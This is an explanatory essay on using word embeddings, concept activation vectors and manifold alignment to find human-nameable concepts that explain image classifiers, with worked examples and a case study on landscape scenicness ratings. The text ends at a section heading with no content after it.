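# Using word embeddings to find concepts that explain image classifiers

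## What concept explanations need and what word embeddings offer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra", "fire engine" or "cab". Most are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numerical settings learned from labelled photographs. These networks can be very accurate, but they have millions of settings, and nobody can tell from reading them why a given photograph was classified as "zebra". Concept-based explanations try to answer this by describing a network's behaviour in terms of concepts, which are properties, objects, materials or scenes that a person can recognise in an image and name, such as stripes, snow or asphalt. Someone must first decide which concepts to try. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers computed from large bodies of text, can be used to propose them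 automatically.

### Activations and heat maps

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes in the image's pixel values, each later layer takes in the output of the one before it, and the last produces a score for every class. The list of numbers a layer produces for an image is called the image's activation at that layer. In ResNet50, a standard network for photographs, the activation near the end of the network has 2,048 entries, so one can think of each photograph as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. The entries have no labels, and a person can't tell anything about the picture by reading them.

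An older style of explanation, the heat map or saliency map, colours each pixel of a photograph according to how much a small change in that pixel would change the class score. It shows which parts of the photograph influenced the target classifier (the network one wants to explain), but not which concepts the classifier detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ResNet50 that classified an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The analysis traced the error to two concepts: "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they shovel snow off a driveway. Colour over the astronaut's legs could not have shown a viewer that the classifier treated the trousers as ski pants. More generally, *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) warns that what a person sees in the highlighted area may differ from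 what the model responds to there.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people misread heat maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, sometimes the wrong one. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. The researchers then showed heat maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption had each been to the network. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two kinds of heat map and three classes, so the result may not hold for every pixel-based method.

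### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed looking for a concept inside the classifier's activations. An analyst collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of beaches, and a set of counter-images that do not, often random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the target classifier and records their activations at one chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept images.

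For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, so each activation is a pair of numbers. Three beach photographs give (4, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 4), and three counter-images give (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Neither neuron separates the groups by itself, because on each one a beach photograph has a 2 while a counter-image has a 3. But the two numbers add up to at least 6 for every beach photograph and at most 3 for every counter-image. The line where they add up to 4.5 runs midway between the groups, and the CAV for "beach" is the direction perpendicular to that line, (1, 1).

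A new image's score is the dot product of its activation and the CAV (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) minus 4.5. An image at (5, 1) scores 1.5, which puts it on the beach side of the line, while an image at (1, 2) scores −1.5 and lies on the other side. With 2,048 neurons, the boundary is a hyperplane instead of a line, but the arithmetic is the same.

The method does not change the target classifier, and the concept need not be one of its classes. It also needs few images. Kim and colleagues used 30 images per concept, collected with a search engine, to find that arms mattered to the class "dumbbell". *Concept Discovery for The Interpretation of Landscape Scenicness* (Arendsen, Marcos and Tuia, 2020) varied the number of images and found that accuracy leveled off at about 40 concept images and 200 counter-images for most concepts.

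A CAV is only as good as its images, though. Any two sets of photographs will yield a vector, even if they are chosen at random, so Kim and colleagues attach a significance test to TCAV, their measure of how strongly a class depends on a concept. A CAV also reflects whatever its images have in common, whether or not the analyst intended it. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO images contained suits and ties.

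### The problem of choosing concepts

A CAV tests a concept that somebody has already picked. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that there are unlimited possible concepts and that people may test the wrong ones. They found that for one widely used network, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. An analyst listing concepts for "basketball" might well have tested only ball, hoop and court.

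Each concept added to the list also requires more labelled pictures. Li, in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, describes this requirement as a main limitation and adds that an abstract concept such as "happiness" needs more pictures than a concrete one. Arendsen and colleagues make the related complaint that a hand-made collection suits only one problem, so the next problem needs a new collection.

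One remedy is to use a probe dataset, a large collection of images that others have already labelled. The usual choice is Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled from five existing collections for *Network Dissection*. Annotators had marked most of its concepts pixel by pixel. The compilers merged synonyms, removed 29 overly general labels (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images. This left 1,197 concepts, according to the longer journal account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). They include 584 kinds of object and 468 kinds of scene, but only 47 textures and 32 materials.

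Bau and colleagues built Broden for Network Dissection, a method that names single units of a network. A unit is one filter in a layer, and its output for an image is a coarse map of where the filter responds. For each unit, they mark the regions where its response is in its top 0.5% across the whole dataset. They compare these regions with the outlined regions for each concept in Broden, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. They name the unit after the concept with the highest ratio if that ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that moving it changed the number of named units and not the ranking of the networks they compared.

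The labels can only come from Broden, and Bau and colleagues say that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set". In their human evaluation, they took the units of one network that people could interpret and asked raters whether a given label described most of the image patches to which the unit responded most strongly. At the highest layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the phrases that people had written. At the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to a shortage of suitable colour and texture concepts in Broden. In one case, the method gave the label "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

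A different remedy, Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE method, needs no list. It cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then passes each segment through a network, groups segments whose activations are similar, discards the outliers, and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. The jerseys were found this way. The groups also look coherent to people. When asked to find the odd one out among six pictures, participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with hand-labelled concepts.

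But ACE produces groups of image patches without names, so people have to name them. When 30 participants described each group in a word, 56% of them on average chose the most frequent word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Ghorbani and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups have a consistent verbal meaning. However, on average more than four in ten participants gave some other word, and an explanation based on "person" differs from one based on "face". Researchers are still working on automatic discovery. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) learn CAVs for class-specific concepts without manual supervision and draw a separate heat map for each concept.

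### Word embeddings

Broden names only a few concepts, and ACE finds groups without naming them. Language has many more names, and there is a standard way to arrange them by meaning. It is based on linguists' observation in the 1950s that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) quotes the linguist J. R. Firth's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but who reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, is served over rice and has leaves, will correctly guess from the neighbouring words alone that it is a leafy green like spinach or chard. A word embedding is a vector that a computer derives for a word from the words that appear near it.

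Skip-gram learns the vectors by prediction. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) refined the method. Every word starts with random numbers. Whenever the program finds "apricot" near "jam" in the text, it shifts the two words' vectors so that their dot product rises. It also draws a few words at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and shifts their vectors so that their dot products with "apricot" fall. (Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour.) After training on a billion words of news, the vectors for words that appear in similar contexts are close together. Some relations between words also correspond to directions. For example, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector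 whose nearest word is "Paris", although nobody gave the program any information about capitals.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from a table that records, for every pair of words, how often one occurs within ten words of the other, with distant pairs counting for less. Ratios computed from these counts are informative. In a corpus of six billion words and punctuation marks, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which goes with both, and for "fashion" (0.96), which goes with neither. To reproduce such ratios, training adjusts the word vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is as close as possible to the logarithm of their count. It gives rare pairs less weight because their counts are noisy.

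To compare two word vectors, researchers normally use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w is the dot product and |v| is the length of v. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so without dividing by the lengths they would look similar to everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that uses raw counts instead of learned vectors. In Wikipedia text, the words "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near "cherry" 442, 8 and 2 times, near "digital" 5, 1,683 and 1,670 times, and near "information" 5, 3,982 and 3,325 times. The dot product of "cherry" and "information" is 40,716 and their lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so their cosine is 0.018. The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996.

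High similarity does not always mean that two words name similar things. Jurafsky and Martin point out that counting over a wide stretch of text gives high similarity to words that share a topic, such as "coffee" and "cup". GloVe counts over a wide stretch, ten words on either side. Each word also has only one vector, even if it has several meanings.

Word embeddings are attractive for concept discovery because their vocabularies are large. The version of GloVe that Arendsen and colleagues use has 400,000 words in 300 dimensions, more than 300 times as many entries as Broden has concepts. GloVe also covers many specialist terms. In one set of GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbours of "frog" include "toad" and "lizard", but also the frog genera "litoria" and "eleutherodactylus". *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) presents two sets of vectors trained on more recent text,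 with about 1.3 million and 1.2 million words, including "covid", which the 2014 vectors lack. However, the new 300-dimensional vectors agree somewhat less well with human judgements of word similarity than the old ones.

### The proposal

Arendsen and colleagues suggest aligning the image feature space with the word embedding space. Some concepts have both a word vector and a CAV learned from a probe dataset such as Broden. An analyst can use these matched concepts to compute a mapping that places image features and word vectors in one common space. The mapping also applies to every other word in the vocabulary, including the hundreds of thousands for which nobody has collected pictures. The analyst can then find the words nearest to the images of interest and treat them as candidate concepts, which must still be tested on the target classifier. The approach relies on the two spaces having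 similar neighbourhoods. If "hill" lies close to "mountain" in the word embedding space, pictures of hills should lie close to pictures of mountains in the activations of a network trained on images.

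## Checking that word vectors and image features share structure

Before building any mapping, an analyst can check whether the two spaces arrange concepts similarly, for example whether hills lie near mountains in both. The analyst can't compare activations and word vectors directly, because they differ in length and their entries do not correspond. But both spaces cover the same concepts, so the analyst can calculate how similar each concept is to every other concept, once from image activations and once from word vectors, and compare the two sets of similarities. Neuroscientists had already compared word vectors with brain recordings in this way. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe (2018), in *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information*, applied the idea to image classifiers, and Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021), in *Words as a window*, extended the study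 to about five times as many concepts.

### The 2 vs. 2 test

The test starts with one image for each concept. The analyst runs each image through the classifier, records its activations at one layer, and computes the Pearson correlation between the activations for every pair of images. (Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean from its entries.) These correlations form a square table with one row and one column per concept. A second table of the same size holds the correlations between the concepts' word vectors.

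Next, the analyst picks two concepts, i and j, takes their rows from both tables, and deletes columns i and j from all four rows. The deleted entries are each concept's correlation with itself, which is always 1, and its correlation with the other member of the pair. If they stayed in, a concept's image row and word row would both have a 1 in the same place and would match partly for that reason. Write I_i for what remains of concept i's row in the image table, and W_i for what remains of its row in the word table. The pair passes if

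corr(I_i, W_i) + corr(I_j, W_j) > corr(I_i, W_j) + corr(I_j, W_i)

The left side matches each concept's image row with its own word row, and the right side swaps the words.

Here is one test with invented numbers. The two concepts are "dog" and "truck", and the tables contain four others.

| Row | cat | horse | bus | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, images | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| dog, words | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
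| truck, images | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| truck, words | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Subtracting the means turns the two "dog" rows into (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2). Their dot product is 0.16 and their lengths are about 0.447 and 0.4, so their correlation is 0.89. The two "truck" rows have a correlation of 0.93, so the left side is about 1.8. With the words swapped, the correlations are −0.96 and −0.91, so the right side is about −1.9 and the pair passes easily.

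Suppose we replace "truck" with "wolf", whose image row is (0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and whose word row is (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Dogs and wolves resemble the same things, so all four correlations are at least 0.89. The left side is 1.87 and the right side is 1.93, so the pair fails, even though wolves are near cats and horses and far from buses in both tables.

The analyst repeats the test for every possible pair, and the accuracy is the percentage of pairs that pass. Two unrelated tables would score about 50%. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe point out that correlating the two whole tables, though simpler, gives one aggregate number and does not show which concepts contributed to it.

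### Agreement by layer, word model and training

Dharmaretnam and colleagues tested three networks. ResNet50 and Inception-v3 were already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The researchers trained the third, FractalNet, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They used the class names as concepts and took word vectors from six models: skip-gram, GloVe, LexVec, fastText, ELMo, and a set derived from hand-built linguistic resources such as WordNet instead of running text. All six had vectors for 646 of the ImageNet classes, which makes 208,335 possible pairs. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random sets of images and ran 1,000 permutation tests to find how far a score could differ from 50% by chance.

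Accuracy tended to rise with depth, but unevenly. ResNet50 is built from blocks that each compute a change to their input and then add the original input back. Accuracy was higher just before and just after a block than inside it, and Inception-v3's modules showed a similar dip. The end of a block is therefore a better place than the inside to read activations for linking to words. In the 2018 study, which used 166 concepts, accuracy peaked at 94% for VGG-16 (an older and simpler network) and 93% for ResNet50, both at the last layer, and at 90% for Inception-v3, several layers before the end.

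All six word models produced similarly shaped curves. LexVec did best, and ELMo and the hand-built vectors did worst. ELMo's poor result is unsurprising, because the model is designed to compute a word's vector from the surrounding sentence and the researchers gave it single words. The scores were all within one standard deviation of each other, so the ranking is weak evidence for preferring one word model to another.

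In the FractalNet experiments, the early layers reached their final 2 vs. 2 accuracy within the first few passes through the training data, and the later layers went on improving for much longer. The researchers then retrained the network with randomly shuffled labels, so that a picture of a tractor might be labelled "otter". The network memorised the wrong labels and reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images, but its 2 vs. 2 accuracy stayed low. This suggests that word vectors and image features agree only when the labels match the pictures, and that neither the network's design nor its fit to the training set is enough to produce the agreement.

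Dharmaretnam and colleagues conclude that one network "can provide a window into understanding another". They take the agreement as evidence that image networks compute "true semantic information that faithfully reflects patterns in the natural world". The classifiers were trained without text, and the word models that learned from text were trained without pictures, so the most likely explanation for a score above 90% is that both kinds of data reflect the same world.

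But a high score can reflect only rough agreement, because most random pairs of classes are probably more like dog and truck than dog and wolf. Even the first layer of VGG-16, which responds to little more than edges and simple shapes, scored above chance in the 2018 study. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe suggest that man-made objects have more straight lines and natural ones more curves, which is enough to tell some pairs apart. In the 2021 study, the researchers tested harder pairs by altering images slightly to make Inception-v3 misclassify them. They then checked at each layer whether the activation was closer to the word vector for the true class or the false one. When the two classes were close in meaning, the result stayed near chance through most of the network.

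Another limitation is that every concept in these experiments was a class the network had learned to recognise. An analyst looking for explanations also wants words such as "stripes" or "snow", and a good score on class names does not guarantee that the two spaces share structure for those words.

### How closely vision and language models agree

Later research has measured the agreement in more detail, mostly with much larger models. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) compared four families of language models with three kinds of image network, including ResNet. It found partial convergence, limited by how many meanings a word has, how frequent it is and how widely a concept's examples vary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) went further, conjecturing that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a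 shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied data drive the convergence.

The usual evidence that word vectors and image features share structure is neighbour overlap. Researchers take 1,024 captioned images, find each image's ten nearest images in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest captions in a language model, and calculate the fraction of the ten that coincide. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of at most 0.143 between a vision model and a language model on Wikipedia images with short, noisy captions, and more than 0.3 on images with clean captions written by people. Two vision models, or two language models, score about 0.5. As in the older studies, the agreement appeared mainly in the later layers, although the last layer was never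 the best.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 items are too few. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, they may pick different but reasonable neighbours. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption may pick a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models held steady only when the neighbourhood was defined as the nearest 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection. The two kinds of model thus agree on broad categories but order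 the items within a category differently.

One of their measurements is close to what concept discovery requires. They averaged the activations for each ImageNet class, did the same for captions of those images, and correlated the distances between classes in the two spaces. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The two spaces therefore agree substantially on whole classes, but their agreement on finer distinctions is unreliable.

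Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that some similarity scores rise simply because a model has longer activations or because the researcher searched more pairs of layers for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and one measure of its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. If so, looking up the nearest words is better justified than interpreting exact distances. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours among 1,024 items is already a coarse measure, so the surviving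 agreement may be the same broad agreement on categories.

Part of the dispute is about what "convergence" means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the criteria from weak to strong in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They note that the Platonic hypothesis is that models agree on the strongest criterion, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weak end. Results on matching images to captions without any known pairs fit this diagnosis. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) describes a method that does this using only the shape of the two spaces. On average, about 15% of the candidates were closer than the true partner, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, an image–text model trained on 400 million captioned images.

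Researchers also disagree about whether better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues used cleaner and more informative captions and found a clear correlation (0.66) between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

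Many of the vision models in this debate learned from unlabelled or captioned images, whereas a target classifier has learned from class labels. FractalNet agreed with word vectors only when it was trained on correct labels. But *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that further training for classification lowered CLIP's agreement with language models at all three model sizes tested. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) likewise found in four vision models that more supervision tended to make the activations less semantically organised. These results are compatible, since training on correct labels can add structure to an untrained network and still remove some of what a network has learned from captions. Training without labels or captions may produce even less shared structure. In *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a measure of transfer between images and text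 stayed near its baseline at every depth in two networks trained this way, while in CLIP it rose sharply in the final layers. An analyst should therefore run a check like the 2 vs. 2 test on the target classifier itself, at the layer in question, and include some pairs that are close in meaning.

### Agreement and use

Similar structure makes it possible to fit a mapping between the two spaces, for instance by manifold alignment, but it does not show that the classifier uses any particular concept in a decision. In their 2018 study, Dharmaretnam and Fyshe took 36 images that VGG-16 had misclassified and compared their activations with the words for the correct class and the class the network chose. At two of the later convolutional layers, the activations were on average closer to the correct word. This difference had disappeared by the last layer. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048),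 but it suggests that for some images the network held the information needed for the right answer and its final layer did not use it. The nearest words at those earlier layers would therefore describe the picture well without explaining much about why the network misclassified it.

Networks can also compute the same function with different activations, which is another reason for caution. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer networks with no nonlinear steps, which compute W₂W₁x for an input x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q, and W₂ by its inverse, leaves every output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. But the activations between the layers change from W₁x to QW₁x, which can change the similarities between them. In one demonstration, a network places items correctly in a hierarchy while its activations, plotted as points, form the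 shape of an elephant. Networks with the same activations can also compute different things. If a network has to tolerate small random changes to its weights, this freedom shrinks considerably, and its activations must reflect the task. Similarity is therefore some evidence about function, but it can mislead. In one case from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that computed the same difficult function looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple ones.

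*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides the best evidence that the shared structure can affect a classifier's output. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They computed the corresponding direction for each class in 19 ImageNet classifiers that had never received text. Using just under 600 class names, they fitted a single rotation from the language model's directions to the classifier's, then tested it on 120 held-out classes. Adding a rotated word direction to a classifier's activations multiplied the odds of the matching class, relative to the others, by about 20. The effect was positive in both directions for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model.

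On a logarithmic scale, though, the rotated direction raised the class score only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction for that class. Closely related classes shared about two-thirds of this rise, so a direction for one breed of dog would mostly raise the scores of dogs in general. The part specific to the class was larger than that of every related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. This matches the finding that vision and language agree on broad categories, and it means a word proposed through such a mapping may well be only similar in meaning to the right one. The experiment tested only what happens when a researcher adds a direction to the activations, not whether the classifier relies on that direction when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

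## Proposing new concepts by aligning the two spaces

Arendsen and colleagues used the similarity between image features and word vectors to look for words that explain why people find some landscapes beautiful. Their data came from ScenicOrNot, an online game in which visitors rate photographs of Great Britain from 1 (not scenic) to 10 (very scenic). The dataset contains about 212,000 photographs, each rated by at least three volunteers. The average rating is 4.43 (Levering, Marcos and colleagues, 2024, *Prompt-guided and multimodal landscape scenicness assessments with vision-language models*).

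Researchers had already trained networks to predict these ratings of how scenic a place looks in a photograph, but they could only guess which landscape features mattered. Arendsen and colleagues first measured how known concepts from Broden relate to the ratings. They then used word vectors to extend the list to words for which they had no labelled pictures.

### Ranking the known concepts

Arendsen and colleagues ignored any Broden label that covered less than 3% of an image, which left 1,091 of the 1,197 concepts. For each concept, they trained a CAV on 40 concept images and 200 counter-images, using activations from a ResNet50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used 70% of Broden for training and 30% for testing. They discarded every CAV with an accuracy below 75%, and 628 remained.

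Next, they scored the ScenicOrNot photographs for each remaining concept, using the same arithmetic as in the beach example. To see which concepts go with high ratings, they used Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two orderings agree. It considers every possible pair of photographs. A pair is concordant if the photograph with the higher rating also has the higher concept score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Then

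τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose six photographs have ratings of 1.2, 1.8, 4, 5, 7.5 and 8, and their scores for "cliff" are 0, −1, 2, −2, 1 and 3. Of the 15 pairs, 10 are concordant and 5 are discordant, so τ is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. Only the order matters, which is convenient because concept scores have no natural unit.

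"Canyon" had the highest correlation with the ratings (τ = 0.47), followed by "cliff", "island", "valley" and "ocean". "Building" had the lowest, at −0.39, just below "street", "sidewalk" and "crosswalk". Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.47 means that the more scenic of two photographs also had the higher "canyon" score about 74% of the time. This is high for a single concept, given that a network trained on the full set of ratings reached a τ of 0.651 in tests by Levering and colleagues.

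To check the scores, Arendsen and colleagues plotted each photograph's "mountain" score on a map of the northern UK. The high scores matched the high ground on an elevation map. But the concepts at the top of the ranking are not separate influences, because a photograph that scores high for "canyon" will often score high for "cliff", "valley" and "mountain" too. Few British landscapes are canyons in the usual sense. The ranking is therefore better evidence that people like steep, rocky scenery than that they like canyons.

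### Manifold alignment

Broden has no pictures labelled "outcrop", so an analyst can't train a CAV for that word. To score photographs for it, Arendsen and colleagues had to place its word vector in the same space as the photographs. They did this by manifold alignment, a family of methods that map datasets with different measurements into one shared space. (A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, on which researchers assume that the data points lie.)

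Their version comes from *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation Using Manifold Alignment* (Wang and Mahadevan, 2011), where it was meant for tasks such as using labelled English and Italian documents to classify Arabic ones. Two of the landscape study's three authors had already worked with it on satellite images. *Multi-temporal and multi-source remote sensing image classification by nonlinear relative normalization* (Tuia, Marcos and Camps-Valls, 2016) aligned images of the Lausanne area, which had eight wavelength bands, with an image of Zurich, which had four. A computer can't directly compare a pixel described by eight numbers with one described by four. But if an analyst labels some pixels in each image as trees, roads and so on, the computer can look for mappings that bring trees together with trees and roads with roads, and then apply those mappings to the other pixels.

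In the landscape study, CAVs and word vectors replace the two kinds of pixel, and matched concepts replace the labels. Only 302 of the 628 CAVs had a matching word in GloVe. Many Broden names, such as "parking lot" and "waterfall-block", are not single words, which probably explains many of the missing matches.

The method also uses unmatched points, because they show how each space is laid out. Arendsen and colleagues added 5,052 unmatched image points, consisting of the CAVs with no matching word and the activations of randomly chosen ScenicOrNot photographs. To the word space, they added the ten nearest neighbours of each matched concept, for a total of 2,548 words. They also reduced the image vectors from 2,048 dimensions to 100 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The word vectors kept their 300 dimensions.

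The computer must find two mappings into the shared space, one for image vectors and one for word vectors. It evaluates them using three graphs. Each graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and its sum is the total of the squared distances between linked points after the mapping.

- The geometry graph links neighbours within one space, such as the word vectors for "mountain" and "foothills". It rewards mappings that keep neighbours close together.
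- The similarity graph links the CAV and the word vector of the same concept. It rewards mappings that bring the two together.
- The dissimilarity graph links points that belong to different concepts, such as the CAV for "mountain" and the word vector for "street". It rewards mappings that keep them far apart.

The first two sums should be small and the third should be large, so Wang and Mahadevan put them in a ratio. In the landscape study's version, the quantity to minimise is

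cost = ((1 − μ) × geometry sum + μ × similarity sum) / dissimilarity sum

where μ is a weight between 0 and 1. Arendsen and colleagues chose 0.9 by experiment, which favours matching the concepts over preserving the layout of each space. The dissimilarity sum is necessary because, without it, the computer could reduce the cost to zero by sending every point to the same place.

In an example with invented numbers, the shared space is a single line. One pair of mappings puts the CAV for "mountain" at 2 and its word vector at 1.8, and the CAV for "street" at −2 and its word vector at −1.9. The similarity sum is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The dissimilarity sum, over the four pairs of a "mountain" point and a "street" point, is 59.34. The word "foothills" has no CAV, but it is a neighbour of "mountain" in GloVe. If the word mapping sends it to 1.5, the geometry sum is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is about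 0.0009.

A worse pair of mappings puts the "mountain" CAV at 2 and its word vector at −1, and puts the "street" CAV at −1 and its word vector at 2. The similarity and dissimilarity sums are then both 18, so the loss is at least 0.9. The optimization therefore selects the first pair. That pair also places "foothills" close to the "mountain" CAV, which gives the word a position among the images even though nobody supplied a picture of foothills.

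### The eigenvalue problem

The best mappings solve a single equation, so the computer does not need to try mappings one by one. The equation uses the graph Laplacian. *Kernel Manifold Alignment for Domain Adaptation* (Tuia and Camps-Valls, 2016) defines it as L = D − W, where W is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked points and a 0 for every other pair, and D is a diagonal table with the number of links at each point. If y lists the points' positions along a line, yᵀLy equals the sum of squared distances between linked points.

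Let X be a matrix that contains the image vectors in one block and the word vectors in another, with zeros elsewhere. Let φ be a list of 400 numbers, 100 for the image dimensions and 300 for the word dimensions, which defines one axis of the shared space. The positions of all the points along that axis are then Xᵀφ. Substituting them into the cost and looking for its minimum gives

X((1 − μ)L_g + μL_s)Xᵀφ = λXL_dXᵀφ

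where L_g, L_s and L_d are the Laplacians of the geometry, similarity and dissimilarity graphs. This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. It has up to 400 solutions, each consisting of an eigenvector φ and an eigenvalue λ. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues become the axes of the shared space. To place a new photograph or word there, one takes the dot product of its vector with the matching part of each eigenvector.

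Arendsen and colleagues use λ for two different things. They describe it as the weight of the dissimilarity term and set it to 0.5, but the λ in the equation is an eigenvalue, which is a result of the calculation and can't be chosen beforehand. The 2016 paper by Tuia and Camps-Valls, which they cite for the method, has only one weight, μ, and uses λ only for the eigenvalue. The same is true of *Semisupervised Manifold Alignment of Multimodal Remote Sensing Images* (Tuia, Volpi and colleagues, 2014), whose description the landscape study follows closely. Both the 2014 paper and the landscape study multiply each eigenvector by √λ, which makes sense only if λ is the eigenvalue.

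The algebra confirms this reading. Multiplying both sides of the equation by φᵀ and rearranging shows that λ is the loss for the axis φ, so the smallest eigenvalues give the best axes. A weight on the dissimilarity term would have very little effect. Halving L_d would double every eigenvalue and leave the directions of the eigenvectors unchanged, so the shared space would change size but the scores would keep their order. Wang and Mahadevan say that they divided by the dissimilarity sum, instead of subtracting it, to save one parameter. The value of 0.5 could therefore affect the results only if the software used it in another way, for example as a constant that stabilises the calculation.

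### Limits of the alignment

The mappings are linear, so they can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but can't bend it. *Kernel Manifold Alignment* (Tuia and Camps-Valls, 2015) shows the effect of this limit on artificial data with three classes arranged in spirals. Linear alignment worked when one dataset was roughly a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, but failed when the distortion was stronger. A nonlinear version worked in all four experiments. Even on one of the easier pairs, a simple classifier trained on the aligned data was right 82% of the time after linear alignment and 98% after nonlinear alignment. A nonlinear mapping might therefore link images and words better, but with only 302 matched concepts, it would also be more likely to fit chance patterns.

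The number of concepts causes another problem. The satellite images had nine classes, such as roads and trees, and an analyst would want to separate all of them. With 302 concepts, many are close in meaning, but the dissimilarity graph treats every pair of different concepts alike. It rewards distance between "mountain" and "forest" as much as distance between "mountain" and "refrigerator". The geometry graph counteracts this, but with μ at 0.9 each of its links has only a ninth of the weight of a similarity link. (The total influence of each graph also depends on how many links it has. Wang and Mahadevan rescaled the link tables to equal totals before they chose μ.)

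Each concept in the landscape study also contributes only one CAV and one word vector, so if the two are wrongly matched, there are no other examples of that concept to correct the error. In the satellite experiments, every class had at least ten labelled pixels in each image during the alignment, so one wrong label would have had less effect.

### The words it proposed

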